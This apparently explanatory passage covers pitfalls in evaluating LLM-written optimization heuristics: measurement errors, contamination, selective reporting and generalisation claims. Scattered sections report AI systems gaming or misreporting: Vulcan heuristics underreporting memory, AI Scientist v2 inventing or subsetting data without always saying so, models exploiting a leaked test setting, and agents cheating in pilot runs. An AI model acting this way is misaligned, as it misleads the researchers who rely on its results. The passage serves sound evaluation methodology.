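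Other programs running on the same machine can also distort results. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) reports an evolutionary search that seemed to stall near the end. The researchers had run out of credit with their model provider partway through, and the later runs were on busier computers, which lowered the scores that depended on speed.

A comparison can also mislead when heuristics underreport their memory use. In an early experiment in *Vulcan* (2025), a model wrote 50 heuristics for caching, which means deciding what to keep in a small, fast memory. Each heuristic had to report how much memory its own records used. All 50 reported too little and used more memory than the rules allowed. The evaluator still credited them with gains of 3 to 5.1 percent over a simple baseline that removes the oldest item first. The researchers found the problem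 by reading the code.

An evaluator should measure time and memory itself and stop any program that exceeds its limit. Barr and colleagues add that researchers should use lightly loaded machines and run the tests in random order, so that a temporary slowdown doesn't hurt one method more than another. They also say the reported time should include every run. If a routing heuristic's result is the best of ten one-minute runs, it has used ten minutes. Hooker suggests counting something that doesn't depend on the machine, such as the number of branches a solver explores, instead of measuring time where possible.

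### A measure chosen after the results

A heuristic can lead on one measure and trail on another, as EoH did on one dataset in the bin-packing re-test, so researchers can choose which result to emphasize. Suppose two equally good heuristics are compared on five independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a significant difference by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. Choosing the time limit after seeing how both programs progress also makes a false gain more likely.

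The choice of which result to report need not be deliberate. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory, another automated research system, a task with two equally valid measures of accuracy. When one measure came first in the instructions, the system used only that one in all 20 runs. When the other came first, it used both in 17 of 20. They found no sign that the system favored the measure with the better result. But a reader of the final paper would not know that the order of two lines in the prompt had affected which results it reported.

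The remedy is to fix the measure, the time limit and the number of runs in advance, and to label anything added later as exploratory. Xu, Zhong and Yu followed only part of this advice in their experiment on the centre of the search area. They planned one comparison, in five and in ten dimensions, but did not fix the number of runs. They disclose that they began with five runs per group and added 15 more after seeing the first results, and they therefore call the result exploratory. In ten dimensions, the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training functions made no difference, was 0.047. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but after correction for testing twice it was 0.094.

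### Contamination

Contamination means a model's training data or prompt contains benchmark instances, their solutions or known methods. Its effect depends on which of these the model has seen.

If a program contains a stored solution to an instance, its score on that instance doesn't measure its quality. A program that prints the best known route for a public travelling salesman instance has a gap of zero there but can't solve any other instance. Testing on new instances reveals this immediately, which is why Baek reran the inventory and assortment algorithms on new ones.

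If the model remembers a good method, the program will do well on new instances too. A company that uses it gets a real benefit, and only the claim that the model discovered the method is false. Researchers cannot detect this by testing on new instances, so they have to search the literature. For example, c12 resembles packing curves from 2017.

Information can also leak through the prompt. In three of Gallego's tasks, the description mistakenly mentioned the setting reserved for the final test. In four cases, a model wrote a special branch for that setting, and the program passed. When Gallego repeated the three tasks with the information removed, all four branches disappeared. One GPT-5.5 program had been 2.31 times as fast as the original on the reserved setting, but the program written without the hint ran at 0.68 times the original speed. The leak inflated these particular results, but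 the overall share of programs that passed did not change when it was removed.

A model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends, offers some protection against memorised results. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models with a January 2025 cut-off, some months before Google published AlphaEvolve's results, so the models couldn't have memorised them. This protection disappears if an agent can search the web during the test.

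### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose a new heuristic solves 90 of 100 instances with an average gap of 2 percent and crashes on the other ten. The baseline solves all 100, with an average gap of 1.5 percent on those 90 and 10 percent on the other ten, or 2.35 percent overall. If the developers average each program's gap over only the instances it solved, the new heuristic seems to win by 0.35 percentage points. But its average gap is larger than the baseline's on the 90 instances that both programs solved. Developers can avoid this error by deciding in advance how to score a failure, as the SAT Competition does with its PAR-2 score.

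Whole experiments can go unreported in the same way. Hooker describes how developers publish a new algorithm if it wins on the benchmark and dismiss it as a failure if it loses. This also shapes the benchmarks over time, because test problems usually first appear in papers about algorithms that solve them well. The standard collections therefore favour problems that existing methods handle easily, and later algorithms have to do well on those problems.

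Developers can also leave out results when a heuristic makes random choices, by running it several times and reporting one number. In *Fair Comparison of Population-based Heuristic Approaches*, Csébfalvi and Csébfalvi (2012) criticise this practice, which they call "one problem - one result", and ask for at least a small sample of runs.

Automated systems can leave out facts that a person would be expected to state. Luo and colleagues added errors to a dataset's labels so that no valid method should score much above 70 or 80 percent on average. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97 percent or more in 4 of 20 runs. In these runs it had used only part of the data or invented new data, and its papers did not always mention this.

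### Which of the 1995 warnings do people still ignore?

Operations researchers knew about most of these problems thirty years ago. Barr and colleagues asked authors to make their results reproducible, describe the code, machine and timing exactly, explain how they set each parameter, use statistical methods to design the experiment, and compare with the best available methods. They also asked authors to test many classes of problem, repeat runs of randomized heuristics, show what each part of a complex heuristic contributes, and report where it fails.

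Hooker argued that races between algorithms are the wrong kind of experiment for research. A race shows which program is faster but not why, because the programs differ in dozens of ways. Hooker proposed changing one thing at a time instead. In one study of satisfiability solvers, Hooker and a colleague kept a plain solver fixed and varied only the rule for choosing the next variable. Their experiments refuted the idea that good rules look for the branch most likely to contain a solution, and supported the idea that good rules simplify the remaining problem most. Their solver was slower than others in the literature, so the study contributed nothing by the usual standard of speed.

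In 2012 Csébfalvi and Csébfalvi wrote that the problem of fair comparison was essentially unchanged. Some habits have improved since then. VRPAgent's developers published their code, compared it with three strong solvers and tested whether the differences were significant. Several comparisons from 2026 gave every search method the same model and budget, which is close to what Hooker wanted.

Other advice still has little effect on much of the work on model-written heuristics:

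- Several bin-packing papers test mainly against Best Fit, although better rules for uniform item sizes have existed since 2011.
- Later systems kept reusing the same five Weibull lists, despite the advice to test many classes of problem.
- Many comparisons of search methods rest on one to three runs per problem, too few to separate close competitors.
- Google has not published the baselines behind AlphaEvolve's industrial gains.
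- Tests that move or rescale a problem to see whether a heuristic still works remain rare. Xu, Zhong and Yu cite recent guidelines that put such tests at the lowest level of adoption.

The last habit is the easiest to change, because shifting or rescaling instances takes a few lines of code and no further requests to a model.

### What a trustworthy report discloses

A reader needs enough information to rule out each of the false gains above. For a model-written heuristic, that means:

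- the model and its training cut-off, whether it could use the web, and the full prompt with any hints and starting code
- the number of candidates and complete runs, with the result of every run
- which instances guided the search, which served to pick the winner and which were held out, and how often anyone used the held-out set
- the source of the instances and any feature that they all share, such as a minimum item size
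- the version and settings of each baseline, and how much tuning it received compared with the new heuristic
- the machine, programming language, number of processor cores, and limits on time and memory, and whether the evaluator enforced them
- the measure chosen in advance, and any others the researchers computed
- every crash, timeout and invalid solution, and how each one counted
- the difference from the baseline on held-out instances, with a confidence interval
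- the heuristic's code, its solutions and the logs of the search

Barr and colleagues wanted the solutions because other researchers had failed to reproduce several published results, and without the solutions nobody could tell whether the numbers were right or contained typing errors.

The logs matter more now that a language model may run the whole experiment. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of methodological fault, using 200 projects for each kind, half of them faulty. Given only the paper, the model was right 51 percent of the time, no better than guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74 percent of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the faults themselves, so accuracy on naturally occurring ones may differ.

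## When does a win count as a general advance?

Researchers who report that a model-written heuristic is better than an older one may be making any of several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They may mean that it won on one set of instances, on new instances of the same kind, or on every kind that people use. They may also mean that it contains an idea others can reuse, or that they have proved something about it.

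| Claim | Evidence it needs | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Better on these instances | Published solutions that anyone can check | FunSearch's cap set of 512 points |
| Better on this distribution | A large held-out test on instances from the same source | Rules for placing virtual machines in Azure |
| Better on new distributions and sizes | A test of the unchanged heuristic on instances from other sources | RAISE's packing rule, by a narrow margin |
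| Better across the problem class | Instances that other people chose from many sources, with the strongest solver as the rival | AE-Kissat-MAB in the 2025 SAT Competition |
| A reusable idea | A statement of the idea without the code, a test that it causes the gain, and a literature search | The symmetry in FunSearch's admissible sets, which researchers built into later searches |
| A proved guarantee | A proof | Best Fit's limit of 1.7 times the smallest number of bins |

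Most of the wins so far support only a claim about one distribution. c14 beats Best Fit on long Weibull lists with a capacity of 100, and the re-test on 12 datasets refuted any wider claim. The evidence for MDD Challenger goes a little further. It was evolved on lists of 25 jobs and still beat MDD on lists of 500, but stronger methods for the same problem beat it. VRPAgent's developers evolved a separate heuristic for the varied X instances, so their result there is evidence that the search works on more than one distribution, but not that any single heuristic does.

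A claim about a whole problem class is the hardest to support by experiment, because nobody can draw a random sample of all satisfiability problems. The best substitute is a large collection of problems from many sources. Even a solver that wins on such a collection can do less well on some kinds of problems. AE-Kissat-MAB, for example, won overall but was not in the top three on unsatisfiable formulas.

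*Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) makes a claim of this kind for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. Claude agents wrote all the solver's code in a 14-day session. Given ten minutes per level on the same hardware, it solved 10 and 18 more levels than Festival, its closest rival, on two standard collections of 3,272 and 10,043 levels. It also solved 24 levels that no program had solved before. The collections are broad and the rival is strong, as the claim requires. But the lead is only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the levels, and both collections are public, so a test on newly written levels would be useful.

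### Faster in theory, slower when run

A proof can cover every instance of a problem but may not establish what a user needs. C-HD, an algorithm that AI designed in September 2026, finds the shortest paths from one point in a network to all the others. Its proved running time grows more slowly than that of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, on a range of sparse networks, which have few links per point. However, C-HD was slower than Dijkstra's algorithm when run.

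An earlier algorithm designed by people shows how this can happen. On a network with n points and m links, Dijkstra's algorithm takes time proportional to m + n log n. In 2025 Duan and colleagues published a method that takes time proportional to m (log n)^(2/3). According to Quanta Magazine, it works outward from the starting point in layers, as Dijkstra's does, and uses the fact that many shortest paths pass through the same few points. On sparse networks its formula is smaller than Dijkstra's by a factor of about (log n)^(1/3), which grows extremely slowly and is just under 3 for ten million points.

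The formulas leave out constant factors, and the new method does much more work per step. In a C++ implementation, it was 3 to 4 times slower than Dijkstra's on random networks, grids and American road maps with up to ten million points. If Dijkstra's is three times faster at ten million points and both running times grow as their formulas predict, the new method catches up when (log n)^(1/3) has tripled. That requires log n to be 27 times as large, which happens at (10^7)^27 = 10^189 points, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

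The theorem is still an advance, because it shows that Dijkstra's algorithm is not the fastest possible and gives researchers a new technique. But an engineer who plans routes should keep using Dijkstra's.

### Does the No Free Lunch theorem rule out general heuristics?

Some researchers cite a theorem to argue that no heuristic can be good everywhere. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so an algorithm that does better than another on one class of problems must do worse on the rest.

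"Problem" has a special meaning here. There is a finite set of candidate solutions, and a function f assigns one of finitely many values to each. The algorithm is a black-box search. It learns the value of a candidate only by trying it, and it never tries the same one twice. If d_m is the list of values seen after m tries, then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

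where the sum runs over every possible function f.

If three candidates in a row each have the value 0 or 1, for example, there are eight possible functions. An algorithm that searches for a 1 from left to right finds one on the first try for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, and finds none when all three values are 0. Searching from right to left gives the same counts. No other order does better across the eight functions, because the values seen so far give no information about the others.

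Suppose the values never fall from left to right, so only 000, 001, 011 and 111 can occur. The algorithm that starts on the right finds a 1 on its first try whenever there is one. The other needs three tries for 001 and two for 011. The theorem does not apply to these four functions, because the set contains 001 but not its rearrangements 010 and 100.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally on average over a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every rearrangement of each of its functions. In an earlier paper, *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, they proved that almost no sets are closed under permutation. For example, there are 1,024 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of ten candidates, and they fall into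 11 groups by their number of 1s. A closed set must contain all or none of each group, so only 2,047 of the roughly 1.8 × 10^308 non-empty sets are closed.

They also argue that practical problems are unlikely to form such a set. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, ten cities have 181,440 different routes, but just 45 distances determine the lengths of all of them. Randomly shuffling the lengths among the routes would almost never give lengths that any set of distances could produce. In real instances, routes that share most of their links have similar lengths, and local search relies on this.

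The no-free-lunch theorem also assumes a black-box search, whereas most heuristics use information about the problem. A packing rule uses the size of the item and the room in each bin, and a route planner uses the distances. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) adds that the theorem's conditions fail for search algorithms that revisit candidates, as real ones often do.

A heuristic that uses the instance's data can match or beat another on every input. For example, Best Fit never uses more bins than a rule that opens a new bin for each item, and it usually uses far fewer, so it also uses fewer on average over all possible lists.

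*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) concludes that researchers can ignore the theorem in many common situations. It is still sensible to choose an algorithm that suits the problem. The failures of c14 come from its preferences about gaps, which help with some item sizes and hurt with others. Finding out how widely a heuristic can work therefore takes experiments on realistic instances, because the theorem does not settle this in advance.

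### Searches that aim at breadth

A search that scores every candidate on the same five Weibull lists has no reason to produce a general rule. Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, let the instances evolve along with the heuristics. Their system sorts instances into a grid by measurable features, such as how the distances between cities are distributed. Each cell of the grid holds up to three instances, the heuristic that does best on them, and written notes on what works there. In each round, the system does the following:

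1. It picks ten pairs of heuristics, favouring pairs that win in distant parts of the grid.
2. For each pair, the language model writes a program that generates and alters instances. An evolutionary loop keeps the 50 instances that most favour one heuristic, then repeats the process for the other.
3. A small decision tree learns from the features which heuristic wins where.
4. The language model compares the two heuristics, writes notes for the cells where each wins, and writes new heuristics. Some blend the pair, and others adapt one heuristic to cells that have changed little. A new heuristic takes over any cell where it does better.

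The system compares heuristics h₁ and h₂ on an instance x by the ratio of their costs, f(h₁(x)) / f(h₂(x)). On the packing list 60, 80, 70, 90, Best Fit uses three bins and the two-threshold rule uses two, so the ratio is 1.5. On the shorter list 60, 80, Best Fit uses one bin and the other rule uses two, so the ratio is 0.5. A decision tree trained on many such lists could learn that the length of the list matters. Ordinary systems would give the model only the two heuristics' average scores, which would not show this pattern.

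At the end, the system selects a small portfolio of heuristics with complementary strengths. Gungordu and colleagues report that these portfolios beat earlier systems across several problems, problem sizes and language models. A portfolio can be general even if no single heuristic in it is. But it makes several attempts at each instance, so a fair test must give rival systems the same number of heuristics and the same running time.

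The grid also covers only the features that people chose. If no feature recorded the smallest item size, the system could not learn where c12 works. Like the map of winning regions for packing rules, the grid shows where each heuristic wins but not how often a user will meet instances of that kind.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs*, test whether heuristics evolved for some problems work on different ones, which is a more ambitious kind of breadth. They start from delivery routing and add four optional constraints: time windows, a limit on route length, goods to collect as well as deliver, and vehicles that need not return to the depot. Switching each constraint on or off gives 16 variants. Their system, MECo, evolves heuristics only on the four variants with a single constraint. The other 12 are the basic problem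 and the 11 combinations of two or more constraints.

MECo keeps a population of heuristics for each of the four variants, then breeds these populations together to produce heuristics for combined variants. To choose which populations to combine, it measures how much worse each one does on the other's training instances than the heuristics evolved for those instances. For example, if heuristics evolved for time windows reach an objective value of 1.10 on the route-limit instances, and heuristics evolved for route limits reach 1.00, the gap in that direction is 10 percent. MECo prefers combinations it has not tried and, among those, pairs with a small average gap. It scores heuristics for the combined problem on the two separate training sets and never uses an instance with both constraints.

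Each system in the comparison wrote 2,000 heuristics with GPT-4o-mini, using 10 training instances of 50 customers each per variant, and kept four. The tests used 1,000 instances of 100 customers each per variant. The table gives average distances for some of the methods.

| Method | Four training variants | Twelve unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest possible customer | 23.04 | 23.69 |
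| Savings rule (human-designed) | 22.48 | 25.19 |
| EoH | 22.14 | 23.49 |
| MoH, the best rival system | 21.88 | 22.55 |
| MECo | 21.60 | 22.11 |

EoH's heuristics beat the nearest-customer rule by 3.9 percent on the training variants but by only 0.8 percent on the unseen ones. MECo beat the same rule by 6.3 percent on the training variants and 6.7 percent on the unseen ones. It also beat the strongest competing method on unseen variants of a factory scheduling problem.

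The result supports a claim about new variants, with some limits. MECo's lead over MoH on the unseen variants is 2 percent, and both systems' scores varied by about that much between runs. The new variants combine familiar constraints, and ordinary code prevents every method from making an invalid choice, so the heuristics never have to handle an entirely new constraint. For each variant, Xie and colleagues test all four heuristics and report the best. A user could do the same with little computation, but the two human-designed rules had only one attempt each. Those rules are also simple, building a route one customer at a time. The comparison includes no solver like SISRs or HGS, so it doesn't show how the heuristics compare with the best methods for these problems.

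### One solver for each workload

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, from September 2026, questions whether solvers need to be general. If a coding agent can write a new solver cheaply, each user can have one built for their own formulas, and it doesn't need to work on anyone else's.

Satisfiability suits this approach because different formulas need different reasoning. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and a formula requires every two of them to differ. Each pair must then have an odd sum, so the three sums must add up to an odd number. But that total counts each variable twice, so it must also be even, and the formula has no solution. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, applies this argument to thousands of variables in reasonable time. Solvers that guess and learn from conflicts can need exponentially long proofs on such formulas.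 Elimination is useless on most other formulas, though, so it works very well as a specialized solver but poorly as a general one.

The researchers used 31,809 formulas from past competitions, grouped into 189 families by origin. For each family, GPT-5.6 Sol received 80 percent of the formulas and wrote a solver from scratch. It had two hours of working time, up to ten scored submissions and no general internet access. The researchers held out the other 20 percent for testing. They ran this three times per family, once for each of three proof formats, and kept the solver with the best training score. The baseline for each family was whichever of the last four SAT Competition winners did best on the training formulas.

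| Result on held-out formulas | Without checking the answers | Including checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in PAR-2 (geometric mean) | 12 times | 5 times |
| Families where the specialist won | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |
| Families with an improvement of 100 times or more | 27% | 14% |

These are ratios of PAR-2 scores with a time limit of 600 seconds, so an unsolved formula counts as 1,200 seconds. On one family the ratio was about 323,000 because the baseline solved nothing and the specialist answered in about four milliseconds. On another family, the specialist went from 917 times better than the baseline to almost four times worse when proof-checking time was included, because its proofs were quick to produce but took very long to check.

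A run cost 37 dollars on average and took an hour and a half. The headline improvements use the best of three runs per family, which together cost about 110 dollars. A single run improved on the baseline by 4.4 times on average. The first submission, after 28 minutes and 11 dollars, improved on it by 1.7 times.

There was little sign of overfitting. A solver's held-out score often differed from its training score by a quarter or more, but it was about as likely to be better as worse, and the median ratio was 1.01. About 6 percent of the submitted solvers scored more than ten times worse on the held-out formulas, and 4.6 percent scored more than ten times better. But some families are very small, and a family with five formulas leaves only one for the test. The worst failure came from a small family whose held-out set included a formula with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered,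 which the agent had never seen in training. The specialist scored 10,000 times worse than the baseline on that set. Without that formula, it scored 14 times better.

The specialists contain no new algorithms. They do well by recognising what a formula describes, such as rooks on a chessboard, and choosing a known method that suits it. If the formula requires more rooks than the board has rows, the solver can settle it by counting. About 97 percent of the specialists also check whether a formula has the expected structure, and most stop immediately if it doesn't.

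Specialist solvers are easy to combine when each recognises the formulas it can handle. The researchers built a general solver from over a hundred early specialists, and it won what they call the SAT track of the 2026 competition. This was probably the award for satisfiable formulas in an AI sub-track, since the rules kept AI solvers out of the regular prizes and the paper lists satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner. A collection of narrow programs can therefore compete as a general solver.

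Real use was harder than the benchmark. When the researchers put specialists into five existing systems and tested them on new tasks, the specialists beat the built-in solvers in only two, both of which check whether two circuits behave alike. In the others, the built-in solvers had advantages such as skipping proofs, reusing work between related formulas, or working directly on the original problem. In simulations, some form of specialisation was the best choice for most families once a user had more than 2,000 formulas to solve. With only a few formulas, running an existing solver was usually better.

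### Testing the procedure instead of the solver

If a solver costs 37 dollars to rebuild, the procedure that builds it may be the real advance. The claim is then that the procedure usually gives a user with a new workload a better solver than they could otherwise have had. To test this, researchers must count workloads, not instances. The specialists won on 121 of 189 families, or 64 percent. If the families were a random sample of users' workloads, the true rate would probably lie between 57 and 71 percent. But the families are competition formulas that have been public for up to twenty years, so the model may already know some of them and the tricks that solve them. Workloads that other people chose and that appeared after the model's training cut-off would be a better sample.

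Each workload also needs several complete runs to show how likely a single run is to succeed, because a user will normally do only one. Success can depend almost entirely on the workload. With the method that Karimi and colleagues tested, all five searches passed on the Azure workloads and none passed on a synthetic packing problem, so an average over both would misrepresent each.

The baseline should receive the same money and training instances as the generated heuristic. In the satisfiability study, the researchers chose the best of four existing solvers for each family but did not tune it. A fairer baseline would be one of those solvers after 110 dollars of automatic tuning for that family. For packing, the equivalent baseline is the two-threshold rule with fresh thresholds, which c14 at best ties.

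The results also required human work. Before the main experiment, the researchers revised the instructions to prevent kinds of cheating they had found in pilot runs. Afterwards they audited every run and repeated the seven that broke the rules. A company that skipped the audit might deploy a solver from a run that broke the rules.

The test should also use newer instances than those used to build the solver. A random split puts old and recent instances on both sides, whereas a user builds a solver on last month's instances and runs it on next month's. For satisfiability, the danger of a change is limited, because a checker catches wrong answers and a time limit stops slow runs. One specialized solver gave a wrong answer on another family of instances because it dropped minus signs from very long lines, and the checker rejected the result. In packing, a validity check does not catch a wasteful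 result, because a wasteful packing is still valid, so the procedure must include a routine comparison with Best Fit.

VRPAgent offers some evidence of this kind for routing. Its search produced code that beat SISRs in all four reported settings, which is encouraging, although the developers chose the settings. They also ran each search ten times and kept the best result, so a user who wants to match it should plan for ten runs.
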